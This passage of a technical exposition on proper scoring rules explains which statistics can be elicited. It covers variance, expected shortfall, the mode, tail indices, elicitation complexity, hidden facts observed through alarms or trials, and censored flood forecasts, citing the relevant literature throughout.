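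If the evaluator already knows the mean $\mu$, a score can elicit the variance, because the variance is then the mean of $(y-\mu)^2$ and squared error elicits means. If the evaluator instead asks for both a mean $a$ and a variance $v$, and scores $v$ by its squared distance from $(y-a)^2$, the forecaster can exploit the score by misreporting the mean. Suppose it believes that the outcome is 0 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, which gives a mean of 0.2 and a variance of 0.36. If it reports a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, then $(y-1)^2=1$ for either outcome, and it gets a perfect score. Adding the squared error of $a$ as a second penalty only partly fixes this, since the best mean to report is then about 0.67.

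The standard remedy is to ask for the mean $m_1$ and the second moment $m_2$, which is the mean of the squared outcome, and to use the score

$$S=-(m_1-y)^2-(m_2-y^2)^2.$$

Each term depends on only one of the two reports and elicits that number. In the example the best reports are 0.2 and 0.4, and the evaluator computes the variance as $0.4-0.2^2=0.36$. Frongillo and Kash (2015) note in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* that the forecaster can also report the mean $a$ and the variance $v$ directly, because the evaluator can compute $m_2=v+a^2$ and apply the same score. The mean and the variance are thus jointly elicitable, although the variance alone is not.

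### Expected shortfall

Banks use two main statistics to describe how much a portfolio might lose. Value at risk at the 5% level is the loss that the portfolio exceeds in 5% of cases. Expected shortfall, also called conditional value-at-risk, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Value at risk is a quantile, so a tilted absolute error elicits it.

Expected shortfall fails the level-set test. At the 10% level, a portfolio that is certain to lose 10 has an expected shortfall of 10. So does a portfolio that loses 20 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise, because half of its worst 10% of cases lose 20 and the other half lose nothing. An even mixture of the two loss distributions has a loss of 20 with probability 0.025 and 10 with probability 0.5. Its worst 10% of cases consist of 2.5 percentage points at 20 and 7.5 at 10, so its expected shortfall is 12.5.

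Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, explains why this mattered to banks. Value at risk has the well-known defect of not being coherent. Coherence requires, among other things, that the risk of two portfolios held together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. Two independent loans that each lose 100 with probability 0.04 show the problem. At the 5% level, each has a value at risk of 0 because it defaults in fewer than 5% of cases. At least one of them defaults with probability 0.078, so the pair has a value at risk of 100. Expected shortfall is 80 for each loan and about 103 for the pair, well below the sum of 160.

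Expected shortfall is coherent, and people proposed it as a replacement for value at risk, but Gneiting showed in 2011 that it isn't elicitable. Risk managers often compare estimation procedures by scoring their past forecasts against the losses that followed, a practice known as comparative backtesting. If no score elicits the statistic, a procedure that reports it correctly can score worse than one that doesn't. According to Brehmer, this problem led to the view that a risk measure ought to be elicitable.

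One alternative is a risk measure based on expectiles, which is both coherent and elicitable. Expectiles are the statistics that squared error elicits when it weights underestimates and overestimates differently. Researchers still use the level-set test to assess new risk measures. For instance, *Lambda-Quantiles Under the Microscope* (Bellini and Liebrich, 2026) applies it to a version of value at risk whose probability level varies with the size of the loss.

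The other way out is to keep expected shortfall and ask for a second number. Fissler and Ziegel proved in 2016 that expected shortfall and value at risk at the same level are jointly elicitable. Their result starts from a formula for expected shortfall in which $Y$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the share of worst cases and $z$ is a threshold:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha=\min_z\ \mathbb E\Big[z+\tfrac1\alpha\max(Y-z,0)\Big].$$

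The minimum occurs where $z$ is the value at risk. In the mixture above, $z=10$ gives $10+0.25/0.1=12.5$, while $z=20$ gives 20.

### Asking for the expected score as well

Expected shortfall is the smallest expected penalty a forecaster can achieve if the penalty for reporting a threshold $z$ when the outcome is $y$ is $z+\max(y-z,0)/\alpha$. Similarly, the variance is the smallest expected squared error, achieved by reporting the mean.

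This common form explains why both fail the level-set test. The smallest expected penalty is a concave function of the belief, because it is the negative of the best expected score, which is convex. If two beliefs call for different best reports, their mixture has a strictly higher minimum penalty than the average of their separate minimum penalties. Mixing two beliefs with the same variance and different means therefore always gives a larger variance.

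The same form provides the remedy. Let $S_0(a,y)$ be the original score, which is minus the penalty, and ask the forecaster for its best report $a$ together with the score $r$ that it expects to get. Frongillo and Kash prove that the following score elicits both, provided that $g$ is strictly convex and increasing:

$$S\big((a,r),y\big)=g(r)+g'(r)\,\big(S_0(a,y)-r\big).$$

This holds because, for fixed $a$, the formula is the tangent construction for strictly proper scores, with the expected value of $S_0(a,Y)$ in place of a probability. The forecaster therefore does best by setting $r$ to its expected value of $S_0(a,Y)$, and it then receives $g(r)$ on average. Because $g$ is increasing, a higher expected $S_0(a,Y)$ raises this average, so the forecaster also has a reason to report $a$ honestly.

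For the variance, $g(r)=e^r$ gives the score $e^{-v}\big(1+v-(y-a)^2\big)$. In the example with outcomes 0 and 2, the honest report of mean 0.2 and variance 0.36 has an expected score of 0.70. Reporting 1 for both, which got a perfect score earlier, now scores 0.37.

The score at the end of the previous section, for giving an answer with a stated confidence, is another case. Here $S_0$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $g(r)=\tfrac12r^2$. No score elicits that confidence without the answer.

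### The mode

Whether a score can elicit the mode depends on the kind of outcome. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, a score that gives 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise elicits it. The expected score for naming an outcome is the probability of that outcome, so the forecaster does best by naming the most likely one. If two outcomes tie for most likely, both are modes and both are best reports.

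This score is useless for a continuous quantity, because any exact guess has probability zero of being right. Heinrich proved that no other score works for several classes of continuous distributions with a single highest peak, even though the mode passes the level-set test.

No bounded score can elicit the mode of every density. Suppose a forecaster's density peaks at 10 with a height of 0.04, and reporting 10 has a higher expected score than reporting 30. Now move one millionth of the probability into a spike at 30 that is one hundred-thousandth of a unit wide. The spike has a height of about 0.1, so the mode jumps to 30, but the expected score of each report changes by no more than about a millionth of the score's range. If that change is enough to make 30 the better report, a narrower spike with less probability can keep the mode at 30 while leaving 10 with the higher expected score.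 This can't happen with a finite list of outcomes, because the most likely outcome must hold more probability than each of the others.

An evaluator can approximate the mode by giving a score of 1 whenever the outcome falls within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the report. This elicits the midpoint of the modal interval, the interval of length $2\varepsilon$ that holds the most probability. The midpoint approaches the mode as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Heinrich tested the idea on data from a mixture of normal distributions with two peaks of different heights. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, report that he ran 1,000 trials for each of six values of $\varepsilon$, and that the estimate was closer to the higher peak than to the lower one in at most 438 of each 1,000. The success rate fell further once $\varepsilon$ was below 0.1. Dearborn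 and Frongillo add that the estimates were about as bad at finding the true modal interval, so part of the problem is learning from a limited sample. A very short interval contains few data points, so which peak has more of them depends on chance.

Prediction intervals also differ in whether a score can elicit them. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) compares three kinds. The modal interval is elicitable, and its score is unique up to rescaling and terms that depend only on the outcome. The equal-tailed interval, which for 90% coverage runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, is elicitable because it is a pair of quantiles. The usual score for it, due to Winkler, is a penalty equal to the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses it. No score elicits the shortest interval that covers the outcome with probability 90%, at least for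 the classes of distributions that matter in practice, though many forecasters would regard this interval as the natural choice.

### Tail properties

Insurers and flood planners care about outcomes more extreme than any on record. Statisticians describe them with quantities such as the extreme value index, which measures how slowly the probability of very large outcomes falls off. It is 0 for a normal distribution and 1 for the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean.

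If a forecaster's belief is a mixture with 1% weight on a heavy-tailed distribution and 99% on a thin-tailed one, the heavy tail accounts for nearly all of the probability far enough out, so the mixture has the same tail index as the heavy-tailed part. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, call a property a max-functional if its value for a mixture is the larger of the values for the two parts. Max-functionals pass the level-set test, because mixing two distributions with the same value leaves that value unchanged.

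However, no score elicits them. Suppose one did, and take two beliefs with values $x_0 < x_1$. As the weight on the second belief in a mixture of the two increases from 0 to 1, the difference between the expected scores of the reports $x_0$ and $x_1$ changes linearly. It favours $x_0$ at the start and $x_1$ at the end, so the two reports tie at some mixture in between. But the value of the property for that mixture is $x_1$, so $x_1$ should beat every other report, which contradicts the tie.

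### How many numbers a property needs

The elicitation complexity of a property is the smallest number of values a forecaster must report for an evaluator to compute the property from them. These values must together form an elicitable property, and the evaluator may apply any function to them. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced the idea in 2008, and Frongillo and Kash developed the version that most later work uses.

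A property can fail the level-set test and still have a complexity of 1, as the squared mean does. A distribution certain of −1 and a distribution certain of 1 both have a squared mean of 1, but their even mixture has a squared mean of 0, so no score elicits the squared mean directly. The evaluator can instead ask for the mean and square it.

Without a restriction on the reports, every property would have a complexity of 1. The forecaster could pack several numbers into one by interleaving their digits, so that 0.123 and 0.456 become 0.142536, and the evaluator could unpack them before scoring. The same method works for infinitely many numbers, and so for a whole distribution. Frongillo and Kash avoid this by accepting only reports that have an identification function with one component for each reported number. This rules out digit-packed reports but allows means, quantiles and ratios of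 means.

The table gives the known values under this restriction.

| Property | Complexity | Numbers to ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean, or one quantile | 1 | The property itself |
| Squared mean | 1 | The mean |
| Variance | 2 | Mean and second moment |
| Expected shortfall | 2 | Expected shortfall and the matching quantile |
| Weighted average of expected shortfalls at $k$ levels | $k+1$ | The average and $k$ quantiles |
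| Average of all quantiles between two levels | At most 3 | The average and the two end quantiles |
| Entropy, with $n$ possible outcomes | $n-1$ | The whole distribution |
| Entropy of a continuous quantity | Infinite | The whole distribution |
| Mode or modal interval of a continuous quantity | Infinite | The whole distribution |
| Tail properties | Infinite | The whole distribution |

With $n$ possible outcomes, $n-1$ numbers are always enough to elicit any statistic, because the probabilities of all but one outcome determine the last. Eliciting entropy takes all $n-1$. Suppose that two different beliefs led to the same reports. The reports form an elicitable property, so their level sets are convex, and an equal mixture of the two beliefs would lead to the same reports too. All three beliefs would then have the same entropy, since the evaluator computes it from the reports. But the entropy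 of an equal mixture of two different distributions is strictly greater than the average of their entropies. The reports must therefore differ for any two different beliefs, so the forecaster has to reveal its whole distribution to reveal its entropy.

Dearborn and Frongillo give another argument about the mode. Suppose the forecaster reports $k$ numbers with an identification function. All the beliefs that lead to a particular report then satisfy $k$ linear equations. Take a density with more than $k+1$ separate bumps, whose heights are so similar that a small change would put a different bump on top. There are more heights than equations, so we can change the heights enough to move the mode while every equation still holds. The original and changed densities lead to the same report but have different modes, so the evaluator can't compute the mode from the report, however large $k$ is.

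One simple score elicits the midpoint of the modal interval directly. The modal interval's complexity is infinite here because reports are restricted to statistics with identification functions, and the midpoint has none. Complexity figures depend on such choices. With $n$ possible outcomes, for instance, the probability of the most likely one takes two numbers if the forecaster may report it together with a guess of which outcome is most likely. Frongillo and Kash, in *On Elicitation Complexity*, point out that the same probability takes $n-1$ numbers if each reported number must be elicitable by itself, as Lambert and his co-authors required.

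Nobody has proved that eliciting the average of the quantiles between two levels requires three numbers, and Frongillo and Kash list the complexity of the shortest prediction interval as open. Some properties are elicitable once the evaluator knows a second property, as the variance is once the evaluator knows the mean. There is no general rule for when such a pair is jointly elicitable, and Frongillo and Kash give an example of a pair that isn't.

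All these figures assume that each forecast is scored against one outcome. With two independent outcomes from the same distribution, a single reported number is enough to elicit the variance, because the variance is the mean of half their squared difference.

### When the forecaster's model is too simple

The figures also depend on the forecaster being able to hold a wide range of beliefs. If the evaluator knows that the belief is a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts, the mean alone determines the variance, because the two are equal. Statisticians often make assumptions of this kind, which are often wrong.

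Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, score the mean and the second moment separately, then add the two scores with positive weights. An unrestricted forecaster reports both numbers correctly whatever the weights are. A model with too few parameters can't match both, so the weights determine which one it matches more closely.

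Suppose, for example, that the outcomes have a mean of 4 and a variance of 6, so their second moment is 22. A Poisson model with parameter $\theta$ has mean $\theta$, variance $\theta$ and second moment $\theta+\theta^2$. The best $\theta$, and so the estimated variance, is about 4 if nearly all the weight is on the mean and about 4.22 if nearly all of it is on the second moment. Intermediate weights give values in between. Every estimate is below the true variance, but the estimate is closest when nearly all the weight is on the second moment.

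Hu and Kash found the same pattern in simulations that fitted Poisson, exponential and binomial models to samples of 1,000 values from normal distributions. In every case, the estimated variance either only rose or only fell as they raised a weight, and the best choice was to give one of the two moments no weight. They explain this with a theory for two reported numbers, which compares how fast the second moment rises with the mean along the model's curve and along a curve of constant variance. When the two curves slope in opposite directions, the best weights can include both moments. An evaluator who assumes that equal weights are neutral may therefore get a worse estimate than necessary, even though any positive weights give a strictly proper score for a forecaster who isn't restricted to such a model.

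### Asking for the whole distribution

An evaluator who doesn't want to decide in advance which statistics matter can ask for the whole distribution, score it with a strictly proper score and compute any statistic from the report. TabPFN and TabICL, recent neural networks that make predictions from tables of examples, already give a full distribution for each new case. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, observe that the standard benchmarks nonetheless evaluate these models mainly on squared error, which rewards only an accurate mean. When they trained the models further with different proper scores, the choice of training score affected how well the models did on the other scores. Every strictly proper score is optimized by the same report, but with limited data, training on different scores leads to different errors.

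The incentive to be accurate can also be very weak for some features of the distribution. Suppose a forecaster believes in a standard normal distribution but reports a mixture of 99.9% normal and 0.1% Cauchy. The reported density is at least 0.999 times the honest one everywhere, so under the logarithmic score the forecaster loses at most $-\ln 0.999$, or about 0.001, in expectation. Yet the reported distribution has an extreme value index of 1 instead of 0, and it has no mean. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that every proper score has this weakness. Under a strictly proper score, reporting the tail honestly is still optimal, but the expected gain from doing so can be arbitrarily small.

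These limits concern how strongly a score rewards accuracy and how many numbers a forecaster must report. Reporting the whole distribution is always enough in principle, because the variance, the expected shortfall, the mode and the extreme value index depend only on the distribution of the scored outcome. Two forecasters with the same probability distribution for the amount of rain must agree on all of these statistics, even if they disagree about what causes the rain.

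## Facts that never appear in the scored outcome

An evaluator often wants to know about something that the scored outcome doesn't record. A drug regulator wants to know what share of all patients a new medicine would help, but can test it on only a few of them. A plant manager wants to know whether a sealed valve has failed, but has only an alarm to go by. The forecaster has a belief about this fact, but the evaluator must score the report against something else, such as the test results or the alarm. *Elicitability* (Azrieli, Chambers and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly which parts of a belief such scores can elicit.

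### The hidden fact and the observation model

In the main example, a pharmaceutical company has studied a drug and has a belief about $\theta$, the share of the population for whom it works. The company could falsify its report without anyone noticing. A regulator runs its own trial on one randomly chosen patient, and the company's payment depends on its report and the result of that trial.

In general, let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $p(\theta)$ the probability the forecaster gives to each possible state of it, and $y$ the scored outcome. The observation model $\pi(y\mid\theta)$ is the probability of each outcome given each state. For a trial on one patient, the probability of success is simply $\theta$. The belief and the observation model together give the implied outcome distribution,

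$$\lambda_p(y)=\sum_\theta \pi(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta),$$

with an integral in place of the sum when $\theta$ is continuous. In the one-patient trial, the implied probability of success is the mean of $\theta$. A company that is certain the drug works on half of all patients expects success with probability 0.5. So does a company that thinks the drug is equally likely to work on everybody or on nobody.

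The forecaster may report its entire belief about $\theta$, but the score $S(r,y)$ can depend only on the report $r$ and the outcome $y$. Azrieli and colleagues define a piece of information as a way of sorting beliefs into groups. The mean of $\theta$, for instance, groups together beliefs with the same mean. A score elicits the information if reporting the true belief maximizes the forecaster's expected score and reporting any belief from a different group gives a strictly lower one. If a misreport lowers the forecaster's expected payment, the evaluator can multiply the payments to make the loss as large as needed.

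### What the implied outcome distribution determines

By Theorem 1 of the paper, information about a belief is elicitable if and only if the outcome distribution implied by the belief determines that information. Some score can separate two beliefs exactly when they imply different probabilities for at least one observable outcome.

To prove the first half, write out the expected score of a report $r$ for a forecaster who believes $p$:

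$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\sum_y \pi(y\mid\theta)\,S(r,y)=\sum_y \lambda_p(y)\,S(r,y).$$

The belief enters only through $\lambda_p$. Now suppose that $p$ and $q$ imply the same outcome distribution $\lambda$, and that some score nevertheless separates them. A forecaster who believes $p$ must then expect more from reporting $p$ than from reporting $q$, and a forecaster who believes $q$ must expect the opposite:

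$$\sum_y \lambda(y)S(p,y)>\sum_y \lambda(y)S(q,y)\quad\text{and}\quad \sum_y \lambda(y)S(q,y)>\sum_y \lambda(y)S(p,y).$$

Both can't be true, so no such score exists.

For the second half, the evaluator needs one score that elicits everything the implied outcome distribution determines. The evaluator computes the outcome distribution $\lambda_r$ implied by the reported belief $r$ and applies a strictly proper score to it. The expected score is highest exactly when $\lambda_r=\lambda_p$. If the implied distribution determines a piece of information, beliefs that differ in that information imply different distributions, so misreporting it lowers the expected score.

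When the outcome can take infinitely many values, the paper uses a countable list of events $E_1,E_2,\dots$ whose probabilities together fix the whole distribution. For an amount of rain, the events "at most $c$ millimetres" for every fraction $c$ would do. With positive weights $w_i$ that sum to 1, the score is

$$S(r,y)=1-\sum_i w_i\big(\lambda_r(E_i)-\mathbf 1[y\in E_i]\big)^2,$$

where $\mathbf 1[y\in E_i]$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. This is a weighted average of quadratic scores for yes-or-no questions, so the forecaster does best only if its report implies the right probability for every event on the list.

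This one score elicits everything that any score on the same outcome can, so an evaluator learns nothing more by combining several. In the regulator's case, the score $1-(r-y)^2$ for a reported mean $r$ already elicits everything that a score on a single patient's outcome can, and that does not include the company's uncertainty about $\theta$.

Sometimes nothing about the drug is elicitable. Suppose a laboratory passes on the true result of the trial with probability 0.5 and the opposite result otherwise. The regulator then sees "success" with probability 0.5 whatever the drug does, so every belief about the drug implies the same distribution of reported results.

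### A valve and an alarm

Suppose two engineers, Ana and Ben, forecast whether a sealed valve has failed. Nobody will open the valve, and the evaluator will see only whether an alarm sounds. Ana thinks the valve has failed with probability 0.5, and that the alarm sounds in 60% of failures and never otherwise. Ben thinks the valve has failed with probability 0.1, and that the alarm sounds 30% of the time whether or not the valve has failed.

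| | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the valve has failed | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance of an alarm if it has failed | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Chance of an alarm if it is working | 0 | 0.3 |
| Implied probability of an alarm | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Probability of failure after an alarm | 1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of failure after silence | 0.29 | 0.1 |

For both engineers, the expected score of any report $r$ is $0.3\,S(r,\text{alarm})+0.7\,S(r,\text{silence})$, so they rank all possible reports in the same order under any scoring rule $S$. Their disagreement matters in practice because, if the alarm sounds, Ana will want to shut the plant down and Ben will carry on as before.

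Suppose the evaluator asks for the probability of failure and scores the report $r$ as if an alarm were a failure. The score is $1-(r-y)^2$, with $y=1$ for an alarm, and both engineers do best by reporting 0.3, which neither believes. The evaluator could instead adopt Ana's view of the alarm, under which the chance of an alarm is $0.6r$, and compare that with the outcome. Both engineers then do best by reporting 0.5, which is Ana's opinion. Ben's honest report of 0.1 has an expected score of about 0.73, against 0.79 for 0.5, so he scores better by giving Ana's opinion than his own. If the evaluator adopts Ben's view, the predicted chance of an alarm is 0.3 whatever either engineer reports, so every report has an expected score of 0.79.

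### When the link itself is in dispute

Azrieli and colleagues assume a fixed and correct observation model, whereas Ana and Ben disagree about theirs. The theorem still applies after one extra step, which is a derivation from Theorem 1 and not part of the paper. Let $m$ stand for a candidate observation model, and redefine the hidden fact as the pair $(\theta,m)$, the state of the valve together with the way the alarm works. Given the pair, the probability of each outcome is $m(y\mid\theta)$. Nobody can dispute this new observation model, because everything in dispute is now part of the hidden fact. A forecaster's joint belief $p(\theta,m)$ implies

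$$\lambda_p(y)=\sum_{\theta,m}p(\theta,m)\,m(y\mid\theta),$$

and by Theorem 1 a score can elicit only what this distribution determines. Ana and Ben hold two joint beliefs that imply the same distribution, so no score separates them.

If a forecaster might hold any view about the alarm, no information about the valve alone is elicitable. For any probability of an alarm, a forecaster could think that the alarm sounds with that probability whether or not the valve fails, and could assign any probability from 0 to 1 to the failure itself. The alarm probability therefore does not constrain the probability of failure.

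Testing the alarm many times doesn't reveal what a forecaster believes about the valve either. Ana thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the valve has failed. If it has, she expects the alarm to sound in 60% of tests, and if it hasn't, in none. Suppose Carl thinks the alarm has either a loose wire that sets it off in 60% of tests or a dead battery, with equal probability, and that neither has anything to do with the valve. Carl agrees with Ana on the probability of every sequence of alarms and silences, whatever he believes about the valve.

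Partial agreement about the link between alarm and failure lets the evaluator bound the probability of failure. If everyone accepts that the alarm never sounds for a working valve and detects between 40% and 80% of failures, then an alarm probability of 0.3 puts the probability of failure between $0.3/0.8=0.375$ and $0.3/0.4=0.75$. The evaluator can elicit the 0.3 and deduce the range, but no score on the alarm can narrow it.

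Some disputes don't affect which report is best. Suppose a sensor shows "failed", "working" or a blank screen. Everyone agrees that its readings are correct and that it goes blank equally often in both states, and they disagree only about how often it goes blank. The evaluator can give a score of zero for a blank screen and otherwise apply the quadratic score to the reported probability of failure. If the screen is blank with probability $d$, the expected score is $1-d$ times what it would be with a perfect sensor, so for any $d$ below 1 the best report is the forecaster's actual probability of failure. The earlier score for the probability of heavy rain given that it rains works the same way.

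Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, describe a related problem in machine learning. Developers often train classifiers on labels from crowd workers, who make mistakes, so the scored outcome is a set of noisy labels and the true label is hidden. Cid-Sueiro studied the case where the developer doesn't know the exact link between true and noisy labels but knows a class of links that contains it, and he characterised the scores that are proper for every link in the class. The proof of Theorem 1 implies that such a score can't be strictly proper if two different beliefs about the true label, each paired with some link in the class, imply the same distribution of noisy labels. The score would have to give each belief a higher expected score than the other under that distribution.

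### Why more reported numbers do not help

No single-number score can elicit the variance, but asking for a second number solved this. Here, asking for more numbers doesn't help, no matter how many. Ana and Ben could each report their probability of failure and both of their alarm rates, but Ana's expected score would be the same if she reported Ben's numbers instead of her own.

In the work on properties such as the variance, the evaluator sees the quantity it is asking about, and the difficulty comes from limiting the forecaster to a short report. Azrieli and colleagues instead allow any report but limit what the evaluator sees. Elicitation complexity doesn't measure this second problem, which remains even when the forecaster reports their whole belief.

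The level-set test doesn't detect this problem either. If two joint beliefs about the valve and the alarm give the same probability that the valve has failed, such as 0.5, so does every mixture of them. The probability of failure therefore has convex level sets. It also varies continuously with the belief, and a score based on inspecting the valve could easily elicit it. But the theorems that derive a score from convex level sets apply only to properties of the scored outcome's distribution, and the probability of failure isn't such a property when only the alarm is scored.

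### The most likely value of a hidden parameter

Paying 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise can't elicit the mode of a hidden parameter, because the evaluator never finds out which guess was correct. Azrieli and colleagues show that if the parameter has finitely many possible values and some score based on observed data can elicit its mode, then the same data are enough to elicit the forecaster's entire belief.

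If the data are not enough to elicit the entire belief, then by Theorem 1 two different beliefs $p$ and $p'$ imply the same outcome distribution. The entries of their difference $v=p'-p$ sum to zero, and adding a multiple of $v$ to a belief does not change the implied outcome distribution. Adding a small positive multiple of $v$ to the uniform belief gives a belief whose most likely values are those where $v$ is largest. Subtracting the same multiple gives a belief whose most likely values are those where $v$ is smallest. These two beliefs imply the same outcome distribution but have no mode in common, so no score elicits the mode.

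For example, suppose the drug works on 0%, 50% or 100% of patients, and the regulator tests one of them. Certainty of 50% implies the same chance of success as an even split between 0% and 100%, so $v$ moves probability from the middle value to the two ends. One company might give the three values probabilities of 0.38, 0.24 and 0.38, and another 0.28, 0.44 and 0.28. Both expect success with probability 0.5, but the first company considers 50% the least likely share and the second considers it the most likely.

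The same problem arises with the median. A company that gives the three values probabilities of 0, 0.8 and 0.2 has a median of 50%, while a company that gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0 and 0.6 has a median of 100%. Both companies give success a probability of 0.6.

The regulator may need results from many patients. If the share could be any whole percentage from 0 to 100, the company's belief consists of 100 free numbers. The implied distribution of results from $k$ independent patients depends only on the means of $\theta, \theta^2, \dots, \theta^k$, which are $k$ numbers. The regulator therefore needs 100 patients to elicit the mode or the full belief, but only one to elicit the mean. If the share can be any number between 0 and 1, no finite number of patients is enough for the mode or the median.

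### Events after the cutoff

A time limit can also keep facts out of the scored outcome. If a seven-day river forecast predicts when the water will reach flood level, the evaluator learns the actual time only if it falls within those seven days. Otherwise, the evaluator knows only that the water hasn't reached that level yet. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, analysed such forecasts for the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, comparing two flood-forecasting systems for eight places on the Nepean–Hawkesbury river system. In over 81% of the 665 forecast issues, minor flooding did not occur within the seven-day limit.

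In terms of Theorem 1, the hidden fact is the true time $T$ of the event, and the scored outcome is the smaller of $T$ and the cutoff $\tau$. Everyone agrees on this observation model. The forecaster's belief about $T$ therefore implies an outcome distribution that matches the belief before the cutoff and puts all the remaining probability on the cutoff. A score can elicit the forecaster's probability that the event happens by any given time before the cutoff, but not how the forecaster spreads the remaining probability over later times.

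Taggart and colleagues prove that the mean time to the event isn't elicitable under these conditions, even when every mean in question lies before the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 10 hours. One forecaster believes the event is equally likely at any time between 0 and 15 hours, which gives a mean of 7.5 hours. Another agrees about the first 10 hours but thinks a later event is more likely to come soon after the cutoff, with a density that falls linearly to zero at 15 hours. This gives a mean of about 7.2 hours. Both beliefs imply the same distribution of the scored outcome, so the forecasters have the same best reports under every score. The result also covers expectiles and the midpoint of the modal interval.

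Quantiles before the cutoff don't have this problem. Both forecasters have a median of 7.5 hours, and their different beliefs about what happens after 10 hours don't affect it. To elicit a quantile, the evaluator can replace any report or outcome above the cutoff with the cutoff and then apply the tilted absolute error. The best report is the true quantile if it lies before the cutoff. If it lies later, all reports beyond the cutoff tie for best, and the evaluator learns only that the quantile is past the cutoff. An evaluator who wants a mean can ask for the mean of the capped time, which squared error elicits. In the example it is about 6.7 hours for both forecasters.

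Scoring only the events that have happened by the cutoff can rank a worse forecaster above a better one. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products whose lifetimes were the sum of three random periods. The best-informed forecaster knew the first two periods and the correct distribution of the third. A pessimist knew the same two periods but assumed that the third was, on average, half as long as it really was. After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. On those products alone, the pessimist scored better, with an average continuous ranked probability score of −0.237 against −0.315 for the best-informed forecaster. A product that fails within four months tends to have had a short third period, so leaving out the survivors favours anyone who predicts early failure.

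An earlier score for survival data also put the pessimist ahead with a two-month cutoff, even though it includes the survivors. The version that caps both forecasts and outcomes at the cutoff ranked the forecasters correctly. With a six-month cutoff, the best-informed forecaster scored −0.232 and the pessimist −0.275.

Decisions can also prevent outcomes from being observed, as with the official who could take only one of two actions. In Frongillo and Kash's general setting, if the decision rule gives an action zero probability after a certain report, the forecaster's beliefs about that action do not affect that report's expected score.

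### Whether an indifferent forecaster tells the truth

If the evaluator pays Ben only for his implied probability of an alarm, he loses nothing by reporting 0.1. One might conclude that he will tell the truth and that the theorem matters little in practice.

Azrieli and colleagues anticipate part of this in their definition. They require a strictly lower score for reports that misstate the information in question, because a merely proper score can be the same for every report, which gives forecasters no reason to be honest.

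Dutta and Sen (2011), in *Nash Implementation with Partially Honest Individuals*, study how a mild taste for honesty affects mechanisms that turn several people's reports into a collective decision. They call a person partially honest if they strictly prefer to reveal the truth whenever this doesn't lead to a worse outcome than lying. They show that this preference greatly expands what a designer can achieve. With partially honest participants and at least three people in all, a designer can implement every decision rule that satisfies "no veto power", which roughly means that one person can't block an option everybody else ranks first.

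If Ben is partially honest, the evaluator can ask for his full belief, pay him only for the alarm probability it implies, and still get an honest report about the valve. But he would also report honestly about the valve for a flat fee, so the score only gives him a reason to get the alarm probability right.

Ben may also have an outside incentive to misreport. Suppose his firm repairs valves and earns one euro more if he reports a probability of failure above 0.4. He can submit Ana's entire account of the valve and the alarm, collect the euro, and expect the same score as before. The umbrella seller had a similar stake in the rain forecast, but larger scoring payments could outweigh it. They can't outweigh Ben's, because his false report doesn't lower his expected score, however large the payments are.

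Effort can act as a stake in the same way. Under $1-(r-y)^2$ for the probability of an alarm, learning the valve's state would raise Ana's expected score from 0.79 to 0.88, because she thinks the alarm depends on the valve, but it would not change Ben's. If the maintenance records would take Ben an afternoon to read, the score gives him no reason to read them, because a guess about the valve would score as well as a careful estimate.

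Experiments with people give the objection some support, because payment and honesty are only loosely connected. The binarized scoring rule pays forecasters in chances of winning a fixed prize, so that in theory their attitude to risk doesn't affect the best report. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson report in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* that telling participants about the incentives under this rule made them deviate more from truthful reporting. People may lie despite a strict reward for the truth, or be truthful without one. An evaluator may therefore have good grounds to believe Ben about the valve, such as his character or his lack of any interest in the answer, but his scores can't be among them because they would be the same on average if he had lied.

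## Hidden facts reached by known measurements or random checks

The evaluator could not learn what Ana and Ben believed about the valve by scoring them on the alarm, because they disagreed about how the alarm works. If all forecasters agree on how it works, the evaluator can elicit the probability of failure without opening the valve. Suppose they all accept that the alarm sounds in 90% of failures and in 20% of cases where the valve is working. A forecaster who gives failure a probability of $q$ then expects an alarm with probability $0.9q+0.2(1-q)=0.2+0.7q$, so each probability of an alarm corresponds to exactly one probability of failure.

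### Turning the alarm into an estimate of the valve

The evaluator can score the reported probability of failure directly, using a number $w$ in place of the valve's true state. Let $w$ be $8/7$ if the alarm sounds and $-2/7$ if it doesn't. The average of $w$ is $0.9\times\tfrac87-0.1\times\tfrac27=1$ when the valve has failed and $0.2\times\tfrac87-0.8\times\tfrac27=0$ when it is working. So $w$ is an unbiased estimate of the valve's state, coded as 1 for failed and 0 for working.

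The evaluator pays $2wr-r^2$ for a report of $r$. The forecaster's expected value of $w$ is $q$, so its expected score is

$$2qr-r^2=q^2-(r-q)^2,$$

which is highest at $r=q$. A forecaster who believes 0.3 and reports it gets about 0.60 if the alarm sounds and −0.26 if it doesn't. On average it expects 0.09, exactly what it would expect if the evaluator opened the valve and scored the report against what it found.

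The same trick works for any strictly proper score $S$. The evaluator pays

$$w\,S(r,\text{failed})+(1-w)\,S(r,\text{working}),$$

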